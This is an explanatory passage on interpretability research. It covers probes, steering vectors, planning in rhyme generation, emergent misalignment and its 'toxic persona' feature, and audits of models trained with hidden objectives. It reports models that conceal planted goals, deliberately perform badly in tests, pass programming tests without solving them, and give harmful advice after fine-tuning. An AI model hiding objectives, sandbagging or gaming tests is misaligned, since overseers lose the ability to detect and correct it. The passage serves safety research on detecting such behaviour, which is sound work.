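Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and others introduced in 2025, apply this method to character traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an automated procedure that starts from a plain-language description of a trait, collects activations with and without the trait, and subtracts one average from the other. Developers can then monitor the trait during use, or subtract the vector to weaken a trait that further training has introduced by accident. Researchers later made ten vectors, one for each end of the Big Five personality traits. A vector labelled "neuroticism" needs the same scrutiny as a questionnaire score, because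 it may not measure anxiety.

A probe can be accurate for the wrong reason. If both insulting answers in the table ended with an exclamation mark and neither polite one did, the first number might track exclamation marks. The probe would classify all four answers correctly, but it would also classify "Happy birthday!" as an insult. Steering could reveal the mistake, because adding the vector would produce more exclamation marks but not more insults.

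Even a probe that really detects insults doesn't show that the model uses the information. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment might be able to work out from the ripples the word they spelled, but the pond does not represent the word. They report that philosophers commonly set three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents something. The pattern must carry information about that thing, influence the model's behaviour in a way that suits the task, and be capable of being wrong. An ordinary probe provides evidence only for the first condition.

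### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

A single activation is hard to interpret because it usually helps represent many unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of features, each of which tends to be active on something recognisable, such as a particular word or a sarcastic tone. Lindsey and colleagues trained such a network, with 30 million features, to imitate part of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used it to trace which features contributed to an answer, then tested the explanation by changing those features in the original model.

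For example, the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When the researchers suppressed its features for Texas and activated those for California, it answered "Sacramento". This suggests that the model had first identified the state and then its capital.

The researchers also asked the model for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began, so the model did not write most of the line before looking for a rhyme. Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model end with "habit" much more often, and earlier words in the line changed to suit the new ending. In another test, the researchers suppressed the features for both planned words and activated one for "green", which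 changed the ending only if they did it at the line break.

In a random sample of 25 other poems, adding a feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in that word 70% of the time. These results are good evidence that a system trained to predict the next token can consider more than the next token. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the second network may lack features for some words.

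Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) thought the evidence for planning was too narrow because it consisted of a few persuasive examples from one model, which outsiders could not examine. In *What's the Plan?*, they tested 23 open models with a simpler method. To steer a model from rhymes with "sick" to rhymes with "pain", they averaged the activations at the end of 85 lines of each kind, subtracted the "sick" average from the "pain" average, and added 1.5 times the difference to the activations at a single token. Nearly all the models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the correct one.

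To test whether the whole line led up to the rhyme, Maar and colleagues removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. It chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance. They found similar planning in answers to questions. For example, when they steered a model from "eye" to "heart", it became more likely to write "a" than "an" before the noun.

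The mechanism differed between models. Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all of them, but steering at the line break had a strong effect only in two sizes of Google's Gemma, each tested with and without further training. In Gemma2 9B, two components that copy information from earlier tokens accounted for 59–93% of the steering effect in four couplets. The same components contributed little when the model answered questions. The claim that these components carry the plan therefore applies only to rhymes in one model, although planning itself appears to be much more general.

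### From bad advice to a villain's lines

Internal evidence can also help explain why a disposition spreads from one situation to another. Jan Betley and others found that GPT-4o began to express a wish to harm people after they fine-tuned it to write insecure code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that the examples didn't have to be about code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of bad advice in one area at a time, such as health, law or car maintenance. When a user needed money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

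Wang and colleagues then looked for features that could explain the change:

1. They gave the original and the fine-tuned models the same 44 test prompts and compared how active each of 2.1 million features was.
2. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity had increased the most.
3. They steered the original model with each one and kept the ten that most strongly produced malicious or unethical answers.
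4. They suppressed those ten in the misaligned models to see whether the bad answers became rarer.

The strongest of the ten, which Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comic villain, and suppressing it in the misaligned models reduced their bad answers. Their explanation, like that of the persona selection model, is that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, along with those characters' other habits.

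*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) extends this result to four models that anyone can download. In these models, bad fine-tuning strengthened features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened features connected with safety and being an assistant. Steering a single feature could make a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and suppressing such features brought misaligned models almost back to normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

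The 62% figure shows what the model can be made to do, as a prompt asking for a villain's speech would. It does not measure the disposition of the unsteered models, because steering modifies the system, and the added vector may put the model into a state that no ordinary prompt would produce. The suppression results are better evidence about the misaligned models, because those models already showed the behaviour and did so less often when the researchers intervened. The reduction could still be an indirect effect, since steering strong enough to garble the answers would also prevent coherent threats. Wang and colleagues guarded against this by using only steering that left at most 10% of the answers incoherent.

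A single feature doesn't account for the whole change. Steering with the toxic persona feature made models recommend illegal acts more often but didn't increase factual errors, though steering with a sarcasm feature could produce such errors. None of the misaligned models had the same mix of bad behaviour as a model steered with any one feature. The models' state before fine-tuning may matter too. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that activations recorded before fine-tuning could predict which test questions would later bring out misaligned answers.

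The toxic persona feature also served as an early warning. Its activity rose noticeably when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, but the model gave no misaligned answers in the test until 25% of the health examples or 75% of the code examples were bad. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on programming problems, which gave no misaligned answers in the same test but behaved more deceptively in others. However, Wang and colleagues note that their task was fairly easy because they already knew which behaviour to look for and could compare the model with an earlier version of itself.

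### A model with a known hidden objective

If researchers plant an objective in a model, they can check whether a method finds the right one. In 2025 Samuel Marks and others did this with a model that learned to seek high scores from reward models, the networks that score answers during training. The model was first trained on invented documents about a study that had supposedly found odd preferences in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Further training rewarded it for satisfying some of these preferences. It also began to satisfy others that appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general strategy. The training penalised any mention of the preferences, so the model did not disclose them when asked.

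Lindsey and colleagues examined this model and found a feature that, in ordinary text, was active almost exclusively on passages about the invented study or the preferences. They then wrote 100 short questions and statements in chat format, and the feature was active on all of them, regardless of topic. Without the chat format, it was active on only one, a request for a poem, and one of the supposed preferences was about poems. The researchers concluded that training had tied the preferences to the Assistant character. A tester using only plain text would almost certainly have missed this connection.

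To find out whether such features affected the answers, they suppressed them in three conversations:

| Request | What the model added or answered | Directly trained? | Normally | With the features suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A one-line poem | A second verse about the poem | No | About 48% | About 12% |
| A list of top law schools | Advice to call the emergency number 911 | No | 42% | 6% |
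| The same list | Encouragement to vote | Yes | 56% | 0% |
| The best soup ingredient, in one word | "Chocolate" | Yes | Gives this answer | Answers "vegetables" |

The first three results support the idea of a common objective, since the same group of features contributed to quite different additions. The soup result is less clear. Tracing the answer showed that most of the support for "chocolate" came from features unrelated to reward models, such as those for herbs. Training had apparently also created a direct habit of mentioning chocolate in recipes. Suppressing the reward-model features changed the answer even though they contributed little, much as removing a light weight can tip a balanced scale. So a successful intervention shows that a feature made a difference, but not that it was the main cause.

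Lindsey and colleagues knew about the objective before they looked for it. The audit that followed the model's training was a harder test, because the teams did not know what the model's makers had planted. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. This is strong evidence that people can discover a hidden objective without being told what it is. But with only four teams and one model, we can't tell how much of the difference in their results came from their access and how much from skill or luck.

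The way the model was made suggests why access might matter. Someone with the training data could search it for the invented study and learn what the preferences were supposed to be, and someone with the activations could look for features that are active in every chat. A person who saw only the answers would have to notice that chocolate in soup and a reminder to vote after a list of law schools might have the same explanation.

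In another blind audit, a team had to identify models that deliberately performed badly in tests. Sheshadri and colleagues report that access to inputs and outputs alone was not enough. Several internal methods looked promising, but only after the team had learned which models were deliberately performing badly. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) cautions that a method's success when the answer is already known is not strong evidence that it would have worked without that knowledge. The same caution applies to the feature that Lindsey and colleagues found.

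### Fifty-six models and one investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues compared kinds of access on a larger scale. They trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Some versions learned their behaviour from documents that described it, others from conversations that demonstrated it, and all had further training not to confess.

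Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation, which succeeded if any of them was right.

| What the investigator could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper that wrote many openings of texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper that set up many conversations in which the model wrote the user's next message | 53.2% |
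| A helper that wrote many beginnings of answers for the model to complete | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools did not use activations. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with models trained to keep a secret. Internal methods helped the auditor, but starting the model's answer for it, with words such as "My secret is", helped more. These tools require more access than most customers have, because an ordinary chat window doesn't let users write the start of the model's answer or have the model write the user's messages.

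A model's outputs can reveal something about its training. When the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers had to write the user's side of a conversation, it invented users who worked at Anthropic. This led the investigator to compare how the model treated people from different companies. When the investigator could have the model write the user's side, it found the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. None of the internal tools helped.

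Steering the models towards honesty made the investigator less successful because the models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads. An auditor who believed such confessions would have reported behaviour that the steering had created.

Other internal tools did better on some models. On versions that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the average success rate was 46.9% with internal tools and 40.2% with chat alone. One behaviour was criticising AI regulation whenever specific laws came up. The investigator found it in only one of 16 attempts by chat, but in eight when it could also see the model's features, because it could base its questions on features about regulation. With a helper that wrote the beginnings of answers, it succeeded in 15.

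The investigator sometimes had the right evidence and failed to use it, so these results don't prove that activations contain less useful information than outputs. One version of the model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. Its features included one for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles. A more capable model or an experienced person might have investigated better. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviour planted by brief fine-tuning may be easier to find than behaviour that develops during a model's main training.

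An audit that finds nothing is harder to interpret than one that finds something. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their tracing method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they would treat a failure to find a problem as very modest evidence that a model is safe. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the method detects existing problems. In AuditBench, the average success rate was 22.2% on the hardest group of models, while the best tool reached 86.6% on the easiest group.

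Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and that an audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit detects such behaviours 22.2% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to 8%. With a detection rate of 86.6%, a clean result lowers it to about 1.5%. Nobody knows which detection rate is closer to the truth for hidden behaviours that come from ordinary training.
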